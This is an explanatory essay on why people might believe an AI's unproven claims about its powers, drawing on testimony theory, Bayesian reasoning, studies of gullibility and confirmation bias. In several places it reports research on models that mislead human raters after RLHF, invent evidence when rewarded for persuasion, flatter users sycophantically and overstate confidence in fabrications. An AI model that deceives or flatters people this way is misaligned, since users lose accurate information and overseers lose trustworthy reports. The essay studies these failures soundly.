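# Why a persuasive AI could be believed without proof: gullibility, confirmation bias and trust in machines

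## What does it mean to believe an AI without proof?

Believing an AI without proof means accepting its claims about its own knowledge, powers or nature before anyone has tested them. These AIs are mostly chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. They run on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that learn from enormous quantities of text to predict the next word. Developers then train the models further on example dialogues and on people's ratings of the answers. Accepting what an AI says is already an ordinary habit. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, cite a count of more than 700 million people who use ChatGPT every week, and most of their messages are requests for information or practical guidance.

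The worry is that an AI might claim to know something no human knows, or to do something no human can, and that people might take its word for it. This could happen because an AI can become very good at persuading people while remaining mediocre at what it claims to do.

Training can make a model more persuasive without making it more correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage at which a model learns to produce the answers that human raters prefer. After this training, raters approved of the model's answers more often, but the answers were not necessarily more correct. The raters also judged answers less accurately, marking more wrong ones as right, often with full confidence.

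Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, removed the human raters and rewarded persuasion directly. They had small LLMs play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, each with a fixed list of evidence, before a juror played by another LLM. The reward was almost entirely the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction. Against a stubborn juror who started at 10%, training raised one model's average gain from 49 to 86 percentage points, while its invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. Honest logical argument was also associated with larger gains, but the reward had no term that favoured it over fabrication. Because the juror was a machine, the experiment is evidence about what the training encourages but only weak evidence about how people would respond. In a study of people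 by Jones and colleagues, participants who never learned the right answers went along with an always-wrong assistant 48% of the time and an always-right one 38%. The researchers treat the two as equally persuasive.

### Three kinds of claim

The claims that people might accept in this way differ in what could settle them.

A claim of superhuman knowledge has the form "I have solved this problem". On 8 September 2026 OpenAI told reporters on a press call that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Stan (2026) covered the announcement under the headline *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), dated the same day, links to a written proof and a version that software can check. Once a proof like this is public,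 the speaker's credibility matters much less. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) uses this to distinguish verification from testimony, arguing that when people can inspect an argument directly, knowing who made it adds nothing that inspection cannot supply.

A claim of superhuman power has the form "I can predict this" or "I can control this". There may be no document to inspect, because the claim is about what the system will do on request. But people can ask it to perform and count the successes.

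An AI's claims of special status, such as "I am conscious" or "I was sent to you", are hard to check because they come with no finished product and nobody agrees on what performance would establish them. In the best-known case, from 2022, Google's dialogue model LaMDA told the engineer Blake Lemoine, "I want everyone to understand that I am, in fact, a person" (quoted in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, 2025). In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) argues that a machine's statement about itself counts as evidence for what it reports only if it is about the machine that produces it and is caused in part by the state it reports. Šekrst then traced where such statements come from in two families of small open models. The standard denial of consciousness was almost absent from the vast body of text used in initial training, but common in the small, hand-picked set of dialogues used later. A statement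 learned this way is good evidence about the dialogues but no evidence about an inner life, whether it affirms or denies consciousness.

Trusting an AI's factual answers more than its reports of inner states can be defended, because others can check the factual answers and build up a record of how often they are right. No such record exists for reports of inner states. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) objects that people treat what an AI says about facts as testimony but dismiss what it says about its inner states, exactly where believing it would create moral obligations. The objection does show that dismissing a report leaves open whether it is true. But being right about one kind of claim is not evidence for a different kind, so a correct proof about fluids gives nobody a reason to think that its author was sent to them.

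### When someone's word is enough

Testimony is a claim that a speaker offers, or a hearer accepts, on the speaker's word. There is nothing wrong with relying on it. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, quotes David Hume's remark that no reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony, and adds that most philosophers accept testimony as a source of knowledge. They disagree about how and when it provides knowledge.

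The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main camps on when a hearer may believe what she is told. Reductionists hold that she needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. Non-reductionists hold that she has a presumptive right to believe what people tell her unless she has a "defeater", a reason to think the testimony false or probably false. A traveller who asks a stranger for directions to her hotel seems entitled to believe the answer, though she knows nothing about the stranger, and this favours the presumptive right. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey offers a counterexample in which visiting aliens drop a notebook written in what looks like English. It appears to report that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the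 notebook, yet believing it would be foolish.

When an AI claims superhuman powers, the disagreement between reductionists and non-reductionists about testimony matters less than one might expect. A reductionist will ask for reasons beyond somebody's word, which is all that the AI's description of its own abilities and its maker's advertising provide. A non-reductionist will look for reasons to doubt the claim (defeaters) and find at least one, since such powers are very rare. If she also knows that training can reward convincing answers over correct ones, she has another. Both should therefore withhold full belief until somebody has tested the claim.

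An AI's good record on one subject is only weak evidence that it is reliable on another. Critics of the more sweeping forms of reductionism about testimony point out that testimony is not all of one kind. For example, a friend may describe his own taste in music very accurately but be unreliable about politics. Similarly, an AI's accuracy about historical dates gives us little reason to believe its predictions about next year's earthquakes.

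More is at stake if the claim to superior knowledge is accurate. Linda Zagzebski, among others, argues that an authority's testimony replaces a hearer's own reasons, so the hearer should stop weighing them. Lackey objects that this would justify a believer in accepting an abhorrent doctrine from an otherwise reliable pastor, and that hearers should weigh even an expert's word alongside their other reasons. On either view, the hearer first has to find out whether the speaker is an authority, and an AI cannot settle that by claiming to be one.

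A fluent, detailed explanation from a person is some sign of competence, because producing one usually takes knowledge. LLMs produce fluent explanations whether or not they have the answer. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the term "Epistemia" for the condition in which plausible wording replaces evaluation, and users feel they have an answer without having judged it. In the experiments reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Smyth, 2024), longer explanations made users more confident in an LLM's answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

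### How far an assertion should move a reasonable person

Bayes' rule is the standard way to calculate how much evidence should change the probability of a claim. The odds on the claim after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the ratio is 1, the evidence does not change the odds.

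Suppose a user thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI can predict the next day's share prices, and the AI then tells her that it can. If it had this ability, it would make the claim with probability 0.9. If it lacked the ability, it would still make the claim with probability 0.3, perhaps because it is overconfident or tends to say what users want to hear. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.3, which is 3, so her odds should rise from 1 to 99 to 3 to 99, and her belief from 1% to about 3%.

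Now she runs a test that a system with the power passes 90% of the time and a system without it passes 5% of the time. The ratio is 18, and a pass takes her to about 35%. A second pass on an independent test takes her to about 91%. The same sums look like this for 10,000 systems, of which 1% have the power:

| Stage | Systems with the power | Systems without it | Chance that the power is real |
|---|---|---|---|
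| Before any claim | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Those that claim it | 90 | 2,970 | 3% |
| Those that then pass one test | 81 | about 149 | 35% |
| Those that pass a second | about 73 | about 7 | 91% |

The assertion raised her belief only slightly. To bring her even to 50%, the ratio would have to be 99, which means that fewer than one in a hundred systems without the power would claim to have it. Ordinary testimony often meets that standard. Few people say they have bought a puppy when they have not, so a friend's word is strong evidence, even though most people do not buy a puppy in any given week. Repeating the claim adds little, because a system that made the false claim once will probably make it again. If the AI makes the claim five times, a user who counted each repetition as new evidence would reach 71%, but her belief should stay close to 3%.

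Believing a claim without proof means raising one's confidence in it much further than the evidence allows, for instance from 1% to near certainty on the AI's assertion alone. Proof here means evidence, not necessarily mathematical, that would be unlikely to exist if the claim were false and that someone other than the claimant can check. The two passed tests qualify if they are independent. If the AI had obtained the answers to both, the second pass would add no evidence.

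The figures 0.9 and 0.3 are invented, and the true ratio will vary with the system and the claim. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked LLMs to predict whether they would succeed at given tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most told likely successes from likely failures better than chance, which suggests a ratio somewhat above 1. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that models from four families stated higher confidence in fabrications than in correct answers. Given one of each, the correct answer would carry the higher confidence only about a third of the time, so an emphatic assurance from those models should have lowered belief. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared twelve models' predictions about their own conduct, such as giving way under pushback, with what they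 did. When the models had only a description of the situation, the correlation between prediction and behavior was only 0.04. The models also described themselves in more flattering terms than they used for AI agents in general. A ratio of 3 may well be too high, at least for claims about the system's own character.

Refusing to believe any such claim would also be a mistake, because some claims of superhuman ability are now true. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that two weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct, though very hard to follow. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that on 10 November 2026 a committee of five outside physicists convened by OpenAI accepted an AI's proof of one of the two parts of another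 such problem. A starting point of 1% is therefore too low for hard mathematics. Someone who starts at 20% should rise to 43% after the same assertion and to 93% after a single passed test.

### Where belief goes wrong

Several of the errors that psychologists and computer scientists study amount to getting one of these quantities wrong.

Confirmation bias means seeking, interpreting or remembering evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Suppose the user has seen the AI pass one test, has 35% confidence in it, and then sees it fail the second. The failure should lower her confidence to about 5%. If she explains it away as bad luck, her confidence stays at 35%, and the next pass will raise it too high.

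Sycophancy, a fault on the machine's side, is the tendency of an AI system to agree with, validate or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* that researchers measure it in quite different ways. Some count agreement with false statements, while others count endorsement of the user's conduct in a quarrel or failure to question how the user has framed a problem. In the share-price example, sycophancy makes the false claim more probable. If the user plainly hopes for an oracle, and a system without the power would therefore claim it with probability 0.8 instead of 0.3, the likelihood ratio drops to about 1.1 and the assertion is almost no evidence that the system has the power. The user is unlikely to notice, because she hears the same claim either way.

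Automation bias is when people accept a machine's output instead of doing their own checking. A user who does this acts as though the system had passed a test, when they never ran one.

Gullibility, or credulity, is the general tendency to accept claims on weaker evidence than they require, whether or not the claims are true. Someone who was certain of the Navier–Stokes result from the press call alone was credulous, even if the proof is sound. Psychologists dispute whether people are credulous by default.

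## Are people gullible by default?

Much of the dispute is about whether people can understand a claim without believing it. Descartes thought that people first understand an idea and then decide whether to accept it. Spinoza thought that people accept an idea as they understand it, and that rejecting it takes a further step. If Spinoza was right, anyone who reads an AI's claim to have a superhuman power believes it at least briefly, and a tired or distracted reader may never go on to reject it.

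### Gilbert's interrupted readers

Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, looked for a way to test Spinoza's account against Descartes's. Both accounts predict that people who have time to finish thinking will reach the same conclusions. If something interrupts them, Spinoza's account predicts that they will mistake false statements for true ones, but not the reverse. Descartes's account gives no reason to expect one error more than the other.

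Thirty-five students at the University of Texas read 28 statements about the meaning of supposed Hopi words, such as "A twyrin is a doctor". The experimenters had made the words up so that nobody could draw on prior knowledge. After most statements, the computer displayed the word "true" or "false". On some trials, a tone interrupted the students three-quarters of a second later, and they had to press a button. They then took a test on which statements had been true. Without an interruption, they correctly identified 55% of the true statements and 55% of the false ones. With an interruption, they identified 58% of the true ones but only 35% of the false ones, and they remembered 33% of the false ones as true, up from 21%. A general habit of guessing "true" does not explain this, because the students called 8% of the test statements they had never seen false and only 3% true.

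In another of the 1990 experiments, women watched videos of smiling men and learned whether each smile was sincere. Interruption cut the share of insincere smiles they correctly identified from 65% to 35%. Whether they learned of the insincerity before or after seeing the face made no detectable difference. In a further experiment, without interruptions, students memorised facts about an imaginary animal, the glark, and later judged statements about it. They judged 83.1% of false statements correctly when seeing them for the first time, but only 75.5% when they had speed-read the same statement a few seconds earlier.

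*You can't not believe everything you read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993) tested decisions rather than memory. Participants played the judge in robbery cases and read crime reports that mixed true statements with false ones, knowing which were which (Marsh and Yang, 2017). According to Read the Sequences, a collection of essays on reasoning, undistracted participants recommended prison sentences of 7.03 years when the false statements made the crime look worse and 6.03 years when they made it look milder. Participants who also had a second task to do recommended 5.83 years in the milder case and nearly twice that in the worse one.

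These results are striking, but the experiments were small. Each student in the vocabulary experiment saw only two interrupted false statements, so the 35% figure is based on about 70 answers. The evidence that a warning in advance does not help comes from even fewer answers, because only 18 women took part and each saw one interrupted face per condition.

A more serious objection, made in *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010), is that nothing follows from learning that a twyrin is not a doctor, so a reader has no reason to spend effort on it. *Believe It or Not* (Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, 2005) had already tested whether this matters by showing 20 Princeton undergraduates photographs of strangers, each with a statement marked true or false. Some of the statements were informative if false. For example, someone who does not own a television is probably unusual.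 Others were not, since hardly anything follows from learning that someone does not drink tea for breakfast. Interruption made the students worse at remembering that a statement was false, but only for the uninformative statements.

In a second experiment, Hasson and colleagues sometimes didn't tell students whether a statement was true or false. A student might read that the person in the picture thinks things turn out for the best, and then have to decide as quickly as possible whether "optimist" was a word. Students were faster when they had learned that the statement was true than when they did not yet know. If understanding a statement included believing it, the two speeds should have been the same.

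Prior knowledge also limits the effect. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (Kubsch, 2026) reviews work showing that readers slow down at a claim that contradicts what they know, even when their task is to ignore the contradiction. Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann point out in *You don't have to believe* that much of the evidence for Gilbert's model comes from studies that used made-up facts, about which readers know nothing.

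Gilbert's finding still applies, but only to distracted people who hear a claim that they know nothing about and that would tell them little if it were false. Claims of superhuman power may sometimes be of this kind. Hasson and colleagues used some statements that are remarkable if true but uninformative if false, such as "this person walks barefoot to work". The claim that a chatbot can forecast earthquakes is similar, because if it is false, the chatbot is like all the others. A user who half-listens to the claim and its refutation might therefore remember the claim as fact. Most adults, though, have some idea of whether anyone can forecast earthquakes, which should protect them.

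### Levine's truth-default theory

Timothy Levine, who studies communication, also argues that people believe by default, but his argument does not rely on split-second acceptance. In *Truth-Default Theory* (2014) and the book *Duped* (2020), he holds that in ordinary conversation people usually do not consider whether the other person is lying unless something prompts them to. The prompt may be an apparent motive to lie, a shifty manner, an inconsistent story, a conflict with known facts or a warning from a third party. Levine thinks the default serves people well, because most of what they hear is honest.

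When people do try to spot lies from a speaker's behaviour, they do little better than chance. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled the experiments and found that people correctly classified 61% of truths and 47% of lies, or 54% overall, against 50% for guessing. They mistook the other 39% of truths for lies, so the feeling that a speaker is lying has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 (47% divided by 39%). If one statement in ten is a lie, that feeling should raise the probability of a lie from 10% to about 12%. According to Levine, people catch most lies afterwards, from evidence outside the conversation.

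The theory is about honesty, and a chatbot can be wrong without lying. But its triggers still matter for AI, because some of them can hardly occur in a conversation with a chatbot. When a chatbot types a falsehood, the user has no face or voice to judge, and a user who thinks of it as a tool may see no motive to deceive. The remaining triggers are inconsistency, conflict with known facts and warnings from other people.

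### Trust that depends on vigilance

*Epistemic Vigilance*, by the cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier and five colleagues, argues that people can safely trust each other as much as they do only because they also check what they are told. A speaker often gains by misleading the hearer. If hearers had no defence against this, listening would do them more harm than good, and they would have stopped. The paper compares conversation to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust one another not to collide, but each watches where the others are going, mostly without noticing, and pays closer attention when somebody behaves oddly.

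Sperber and colleagues also find a gap in the idea of default trust. Its defenders say that people become critical when circumstances call for it, but people must already be monitoring what they hear to recognise such circumstances. Sperber and colleagues suggest that checking runs alongside understanding from the start. Research on children partly supports this. At 16 months, infants notice when someone uses a familiar word wrongly, and by age two, children often try to correct statements they believe are false. Three-year-olds prefer informants who have been right before and who seem well-meaning. These findings don't show that the checks are good enough, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that children believe whatever they hear.

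The two camps are closer than they sound. Sperber and colleagues allow that people may have some bias towards accepting what others tell them, and they don't think this is irrational, since most communication is honest. They think a hearer tentatively trusts the speaker in order to understand the message, then accepts it if her checks turn up no reason for doubt. Levine thinks she believes it unless something makes her suspicious. On both accounts, people accept a message that gives them no reason to doubt it, so whether they believe an AI's claims about itself depends on which doubts those claims raise.

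### Mercier on why propaganda fails

Mercier has made the fullest case that people are not gullible by default. He bases it on an argument from evolution, which he set out in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. A system of communication lasts only if both sender and receiver benefit from it on average. Some gazelles leap on the spot when they see wild dogs, and the dogs benefit from taking notice because a sick or injured gazelle cannot leap like that. A fetus, by contrast, has no honest way to signal how much food it needs, and mother and fetus both produce large amounts of hormones to little effect, in what Mercier describes as a tug-of-war. Judging by chimpanzees, which generally ignore a helpful pointing finger, he thinks humans started out closed to almost everything and became more open as they got better at checking what others told them, rather than starting out gullible and slowly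 learning suspicion. For this reason he now calls the checks "open vigilance".

Our ways of judging what to believe may have worked well in the ancestral environment but still fail against modern advertising and propaganda. *How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) reviewed the evidence on mass persuasion, including propaganda, political campaigns, advertising and religious proselytizing, and concluded that such efforts generally change few minds. When they seem to work, the message usually fits what the audience already believed. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier also argues that Hitler's speeches did not win over most Germans, according to an UnHerd article on the book. Advertising can be profitable without changing people's beliefs much. Many brands of toothpaste or soda are practically identical, so a shopper loses nothing by letting an appealing advert decide between them, and the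 company gains a great deal.

Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts that responding to such nudges is harmless in itself, but points out that it also gives manipulators an opportunity. A shopper who picks a toothpaste on a whim is safe only as long as the choice does not matter. The philosophical paper *Belief* takes a middle position, describing people as remarkably gullible but able to reject what is implausible or comes from a dubious source. It treats vigilance as part of how belief works.

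#### Beliefs that cost nothing

Many people profess strange beliefs, but Mercier points out that they do little about them. An employee who has seen her boss shredding documents will probably keep quiet out of fear. Yet people who say that the CIA organised the attacks of 11 September 2001 publicly accuse a supposedly all-powerful, murderous agency and show no fear of it. During the 2016 American election campaign, millions of people spread the rumour that Hillary Clinton's campaign chief ran a child sex ring in the basement of a Washington pizzeria. One man went there with an assault rifle and shot open a door, which led to a computer closet, according to Upworthy Science's *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?* If the others had believed the rumour as firmly as they believed ordinary facts about their own lives, far more of them would have acted.

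Mercier calls beliefs of this sort reflective. People hold and repeat them but do not act on them as they do on intuitive beliefs, such as the belief that a stove is hot. Reflective beliefs spread because holding them does people little harm and brings some benefit. They may justify what someone already wanted to do, show loyalty to a group or make a good story. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he adds that people who believe false things about vaccines or elections have also heard the accurate version and rejected it. He thinks the rejection of good information is a larger problem than the acceptance of bad information.

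Mercier's argument that people are careful when they can foresee harm from a false belief helps explain why they repeat many claims they would not act on. It suggests that many people would repeat a claim such as "I can predict share prices", but few would risk their savings on it. The argument works less well when the harm comes later and the believer cannot foresee it. Kubsch cites an audit in which physicians judged 5–13% of public chatbots' answers to patients' questions to be unsafe. A patient who follows one of those answers is acting on a false belief that may harm her health, but at the time it looks like ordinary sensible advice.

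### What an AI does to each check

According to Sperber and colleagues, a reliable informant must be competent on the subject and intend to share what she knows. Hearers can also judge the message itself, by whether it fits what they already believe and whether its arguments are good. An AI affects these checks in different ways.

AI partly passes the check on competence, because current systems know a great deal. But fluency, unlike the gazelle's leap, is not a reliable sign of ability, since a language model is just as fluent when it is wrong. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, calls such features "honest non-signals". People have learned to discount a boast on a cereal packet because they know that anyone can print one. He argues that AI prose is just as easy to produce, but looks like the product of expertise and hard work. Kubsch mentions a check of research proposals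 that a leading model had drafted without access to the scientific literature, which found that 44.5% of the references were invented. Readers cannot tell an invented reference from a real one without looking it up.

Experiments suggest that users do respond to signs of competence. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) found that users trusted a chatbot more and thought it more useful when it seemed competent, but not when it seemed to share their feelings. The topic of conversation had no detectable effect on trust, which is a little worrying because an AI may be reliable on one subject and not on another.

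People have almost nothing to go on when they judge a chatbot's goodwill. A salesman's commission puts his customers on their guard, but a chatbot has no commission and usually no visible stake in whether the user believes it. People tend to become critical when they recognise an attempt to persuade them, and Maynard suggests that they may not recognise one in a conversation they think of as help. A chatbot is also endlessly patient and warm, but it gives up nothing to be so, and its warmth is therefore no evidence that it would make sacrifices for the user. People easily mistake an absence of self-interest for goodwill. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) describes people who turn to AI because they have come to see human advisers as biased, and who take the machine to be neutral. But a chatbot's maker does have interests, and training that rewards a model for pleasing its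 raters can build those interests into its answers without leaving a motive that the user can see.

Reputation normally gives speakers a reason to be honest even when their interests differ from the hearer's. Sperber and colleagues note that someone who deals with the same people repeatedly suffers for misleading them. A chatbot that misleads one user in private hardly faces this penalty, because no friends or colleagues are listening and the next user rarely hears about it. The company's reputation does suffer when enough cases become public, but this check works much more slowly.

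People check what they hear against what they already believe, and an extraordinary claim should fail that check. Sperber and colleagues say that when a message contradicts a hearer's belief, she can reject the message, correct her belief or, if she is confident of both her belief and the source, revise either the belief or her trust in the source. A drunk in the street who reports a white elephant around the corner changes nobody's mind. But people usually believe someone who looks about 22 and says he is 29, because their guess was weak and he is an authority on his own age. Beliefs about what machines cannot do are becoming weaker too. Someone who was sure a few years ago that no AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics has since had to change her mind, and may now hesitate to call the next claim impossible. A chatbot can also build its argument from what the user has just told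 it, so each step seems to follow from something she already believes. The claim can then pass the check without being any more likely to be true.

The most honest way for an AI to pass people's checks on what they hear is to give good arguments. Mercier reports that when people get a simple logical or mathematical problem wrong, a good argument usually changes their minds, even if they felt strongly that they were right. But this protects a chatbot's user only as far as she can follow the argument. Hardly anyone can check a proof about the equations of fluid flow, so most readers can judge it only by its length, notation and confident tone. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that arguments packed with information convinced people most, but that the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate.

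### Trust in what nobody understands

Vigilance can fail even with human speakers, and two of its known failures involve statements that the hearer does not understand.

In an essay called *The Guru Effect* (2010), Sperber argued that readers often judge an admired thinker's writing profound when they have failed to understand it, although obscurity normally counts against a writer. Suppose a student cannot make sense of a passage by a philosopher she respects. She could decide that it is confused, but because she trusts the author, she concludes that it must be deep. She works hard to find an interpretation and credits the author with it. Other admirers do the same, and each takes the others' respect as further evidence, so the author's reputation grows beyond what the text supports. Sperber illustrates this explanation with examples but does not test it in an experiment.

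In *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects and the influence of religiosity*, Hoogeveen and colleagues (2022) showed 10,195 people in 24 countries meaningless but profound-sounding statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual guru. When the supposed author was a scientist, 76% of participants rated the statement's credibility at or above the midpoint of the scale, compared with 55% when it was a guru. Statements attributed to scientists were rated more credible in all 24 countries, although the gap was smaller among more religious participants. Since the statements meant nothing, the difference must have come from their supposed source. The 76% did not necessarily believe the statements, because an undecided person would also choose the midpoint for a sentence they couldn't understand. Participants also had little reason to care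 about the answer, just as Gilbert's students had little reason to care about twyrins.

Both failures could matter for an AI that is thought to know more than any human. A layman who asks a chatbot for a new theory of gravity may receive twenty pages of equations he cannot follow. He would be about equally likely to find them incomprehensible whether the theory was right or wrong, so his confusion is not evidence either way. If he already respects the system, he may count the difficulty in the theory's favour. The system's successes in mathematics make this more tempting, because they show that an AI can produce a correct result that is almost unreadable.

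### Do the lessons of propaganda apply to a private conversation?

Mercier's explanation of why mass persuasion fails is a reason to doubt that people would resist a chatbot in the same way. He told 80,000 Hours that modern audiences are bombarded with messages, often cannot tell where they come from and cannot argue with the people behind them. It therefore makes sense for them to ignore most of what they disagree with. He says people are "mostly rational" with friends, colleagues and family, in that they change their minds when they should and otherwise keep their views.

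A conversation with a chatbot is more like talking with a colleague than hearing a broadcast. The user can object, the chatbot can answer her particular objection, and this can go on for hours. Under Mercier's theory, we should therefore expect a chatbot to influence people more than a poster or speech does. Being open to persuasion is fairly safe among friends, because they know each other's interests and records and will confront a friend who misleads them, but chatbot users have very little of that protection. Propaganda's weak results come from the setting where people are most guarded, so they are poor evidence about chatbots.

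The direct evidence so far supports the same conclusion. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), conversations with an AI raised people's belief in conspiracy theories, although a corrective conversation afterwards reversed the change. This is evidence against stubbornness, but it concerns stated beliefs, and Mercier mainly claims that people seldom act on such beliefs when they have something to lose.

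In 2024, Mercier thought the usual stories of how AI could make misinformation radically worse were mostly nonsense, according to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him. Wiblin described these stories as largely about someone using AI to produce clever propaganda or marketing. Mercier's evidence is strong on that subject, since the public has long had more propaganda than it pays attention to. But his evidence is much less relevant to a person who asks a chatbot a question because she wants to know the answer.

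Maynard starts from the same evidence of human resistance, but hypothesises that vigilance may fail against AI even when it works as it should, because it developed for judging speakers whose fluency and warmth were informative. He also speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable than others. Kubsch likewise acknowledges that nobody has yet measured how much people differ in their readiness to act on a doubt when an AI is confidently wrong. Both allow that people may improve. Maynard points out that much human suspicion is learned, and that people took much of the twentieth century to become sceptical of advertising. They may learn to discount fluent machines too, perhaps faster, though they will not learn from mistakes that nobody discovers.

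Even if Mercier is right about people in general, there could be many exceptions. If only one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users came to believe an unfounded claim firmly enough to act on it, that would be about 7,000 people.

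## How does confirmation bias make weak evidence look like proof?

People who doubt an AI's claim and check it can still end up believing it on weak evidence, because confirmation bias often makes their checks one-sided. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) reviews decades of experiments on this bias. Someone with the bias builds a one-sided case without noticing, whereas a lawyer does so knowingly, and then mistakes that case for an impartial verdict. People show the bias even in abstract puzzles where they have nothing to gain from a particular answer, though it may well be stronger when the question matters to them.

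### Searching, interpreting and remembering

Biased search often means asking questions that invite a "yes". The psychologist Mark Snyder and his colleagues told participants they were about to meet someone, and asked some to find out whether the person was an extrovert and others whether the person was an introvert. Participants tended to choose questions where a "yes" would seem to strongly support the type they were asked about and a "no" would seem to be only weak evidence against it. Extroverts and introverts answer some of these questions in much the same way, so the answers seemed to support whichever type the questioner had in mind. People also tend to go along with what a questioner seems to assume, which can make the problem worse.

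In biased interpretation, people read the evidence they have as support for what they already believe. Darley and Gross (1983) showed two groups the same video of a child taking an academic test. People who believed she came from a well-off family rated her abilities above her grade level, and those who believed her family was poor rated them below it.

Memory can also make evidence seem to support a belief more than it does. When Deanna Kuhn gave children and young adults evidence that conflicted with a theory they favoured, they tended to remember it later as fitting the theory better than it did. Some misremembered the evidence and others their own theory.

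Francis Bacon described selective memory in 1620, when he wrote that believers in astrology and omens "mark the events where they are fulfilled" and pass over the failures. This habit can greatly distort a belief. Suppose a chatbot makes ten predictions about a user's week, and four come true. A system with real foresight would get each one right with probability 0.9, and a system without it could reach 0.4 by predicting likely events. Each hit then has a likelihood ratio of 2.25 (0.9 divided by 0.4), and each miss one-sixth (0.1 divided by 0.6). If the user remembers only the four hits, she will think the evidence favours foresight by about 26 to 1, when all ten predictions together count against it by about 1,800 to 1.

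A simpler mistake may explain much of what psychologists have called confirmation bias. Nickerson reports an argument by Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth-Marom that people consider how probable the evidence is if their hypothesis is true, but forget to ask how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of these two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, so people can't judge it from the first probability alone.

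### The death-penalty experiment

In the best-known experiment on biased interpretation, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979, *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*) showed 48 students two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and the other suggesting that it does not. Guess and Coppock (2018, *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*) later repeated the experiment, and their appendix describes the original procedure and results in detail.

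Lord and colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 24 firm supporters of the death penalty and 24 firm opponents. Each student read about two studies, one comparing neighbouring states and the other comparing murder rates before and after a change in the law. For each study in turn, the students read a card with the result and rated how much it had changed their view, from −8 to 8. They then read about the study's method and what critics had said about it, judged its quality, and rated the change in their view again. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so a real difference in quality between the methods could not explain the students' preferences.

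Supporters gave the study that found deterrence an average of 1.5 for quality and the other study −1.6. Opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. The changes that students reported in their own attitudes are more revealing. In this table, a positive number means a move towards supporting the death penalty:

| What the study found | Supporters, result only | Supporters, after the details | Opponents, result only | Opponents, after the details |
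|---|---|---|---|---|
| The death penalty deters murder | +1.3 | +0.8 | +0.4 | −0.9 |
| It does not | −0.7 | +0.7 | −0.9 | −0.8 |

When the students had seen only a study's result, supporters and opponents both moved toward the position it favored. After they had read the details and criticisms, supporters reported more support and opponents more opposition after either study. Students could use the details to explain away the result they disliked. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that people spend longer on arguments that contradict their beliefs, work harder to refute them and consequently judge them weaker. Some extra scrutiny of a surprising claim is reasonable, but a reader who looks for flaws only in unwelcome evidence will miss the flaws in evidence they like.

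Lord and colleagues concluded that mixed evidence can drive opposing camps further apart, but that conclusion has held up much less well than the finding about biased judgements of quality. Their study had no control group, because every student read the same mixture of evidence, and it relied on the students' own reports of how their attitudes had changed. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found biased judgements and self-reported polarization. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured attitudes before and after has found the two camps moving apart. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), called genuine polarization "a real but infrequent outcome" of reading mixed evidence.

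Guess and Coppock gave 118 people online the same mixture of evidence as in 1979 and, using the same analysis, got very similar results. They also randomly assigned other participants to different pairs of reports, ranging from two that found deterrence to two that found the opposite. A later note, *Errata*, puts the total at 686 people. Compared with two reports against deterrence, two reports in favour raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, among both supporters and opponents. The experiment cannot rule out that a few people's beliefs moved against the evidence, and *Confronting Core Issues* (2023) points out that researchers know surprisingly little about how people respond when evidence attacks their most deeply held attitudes.

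People seem to judge unwelcome evidence harshly while still giving it some weight. Someone who hopes a chatbot can see the future will probably lose some confidence in it if it plainly fails a test. She is more likely to be misled if she chooses tests it cannot fail.

### Wason's number puzzle

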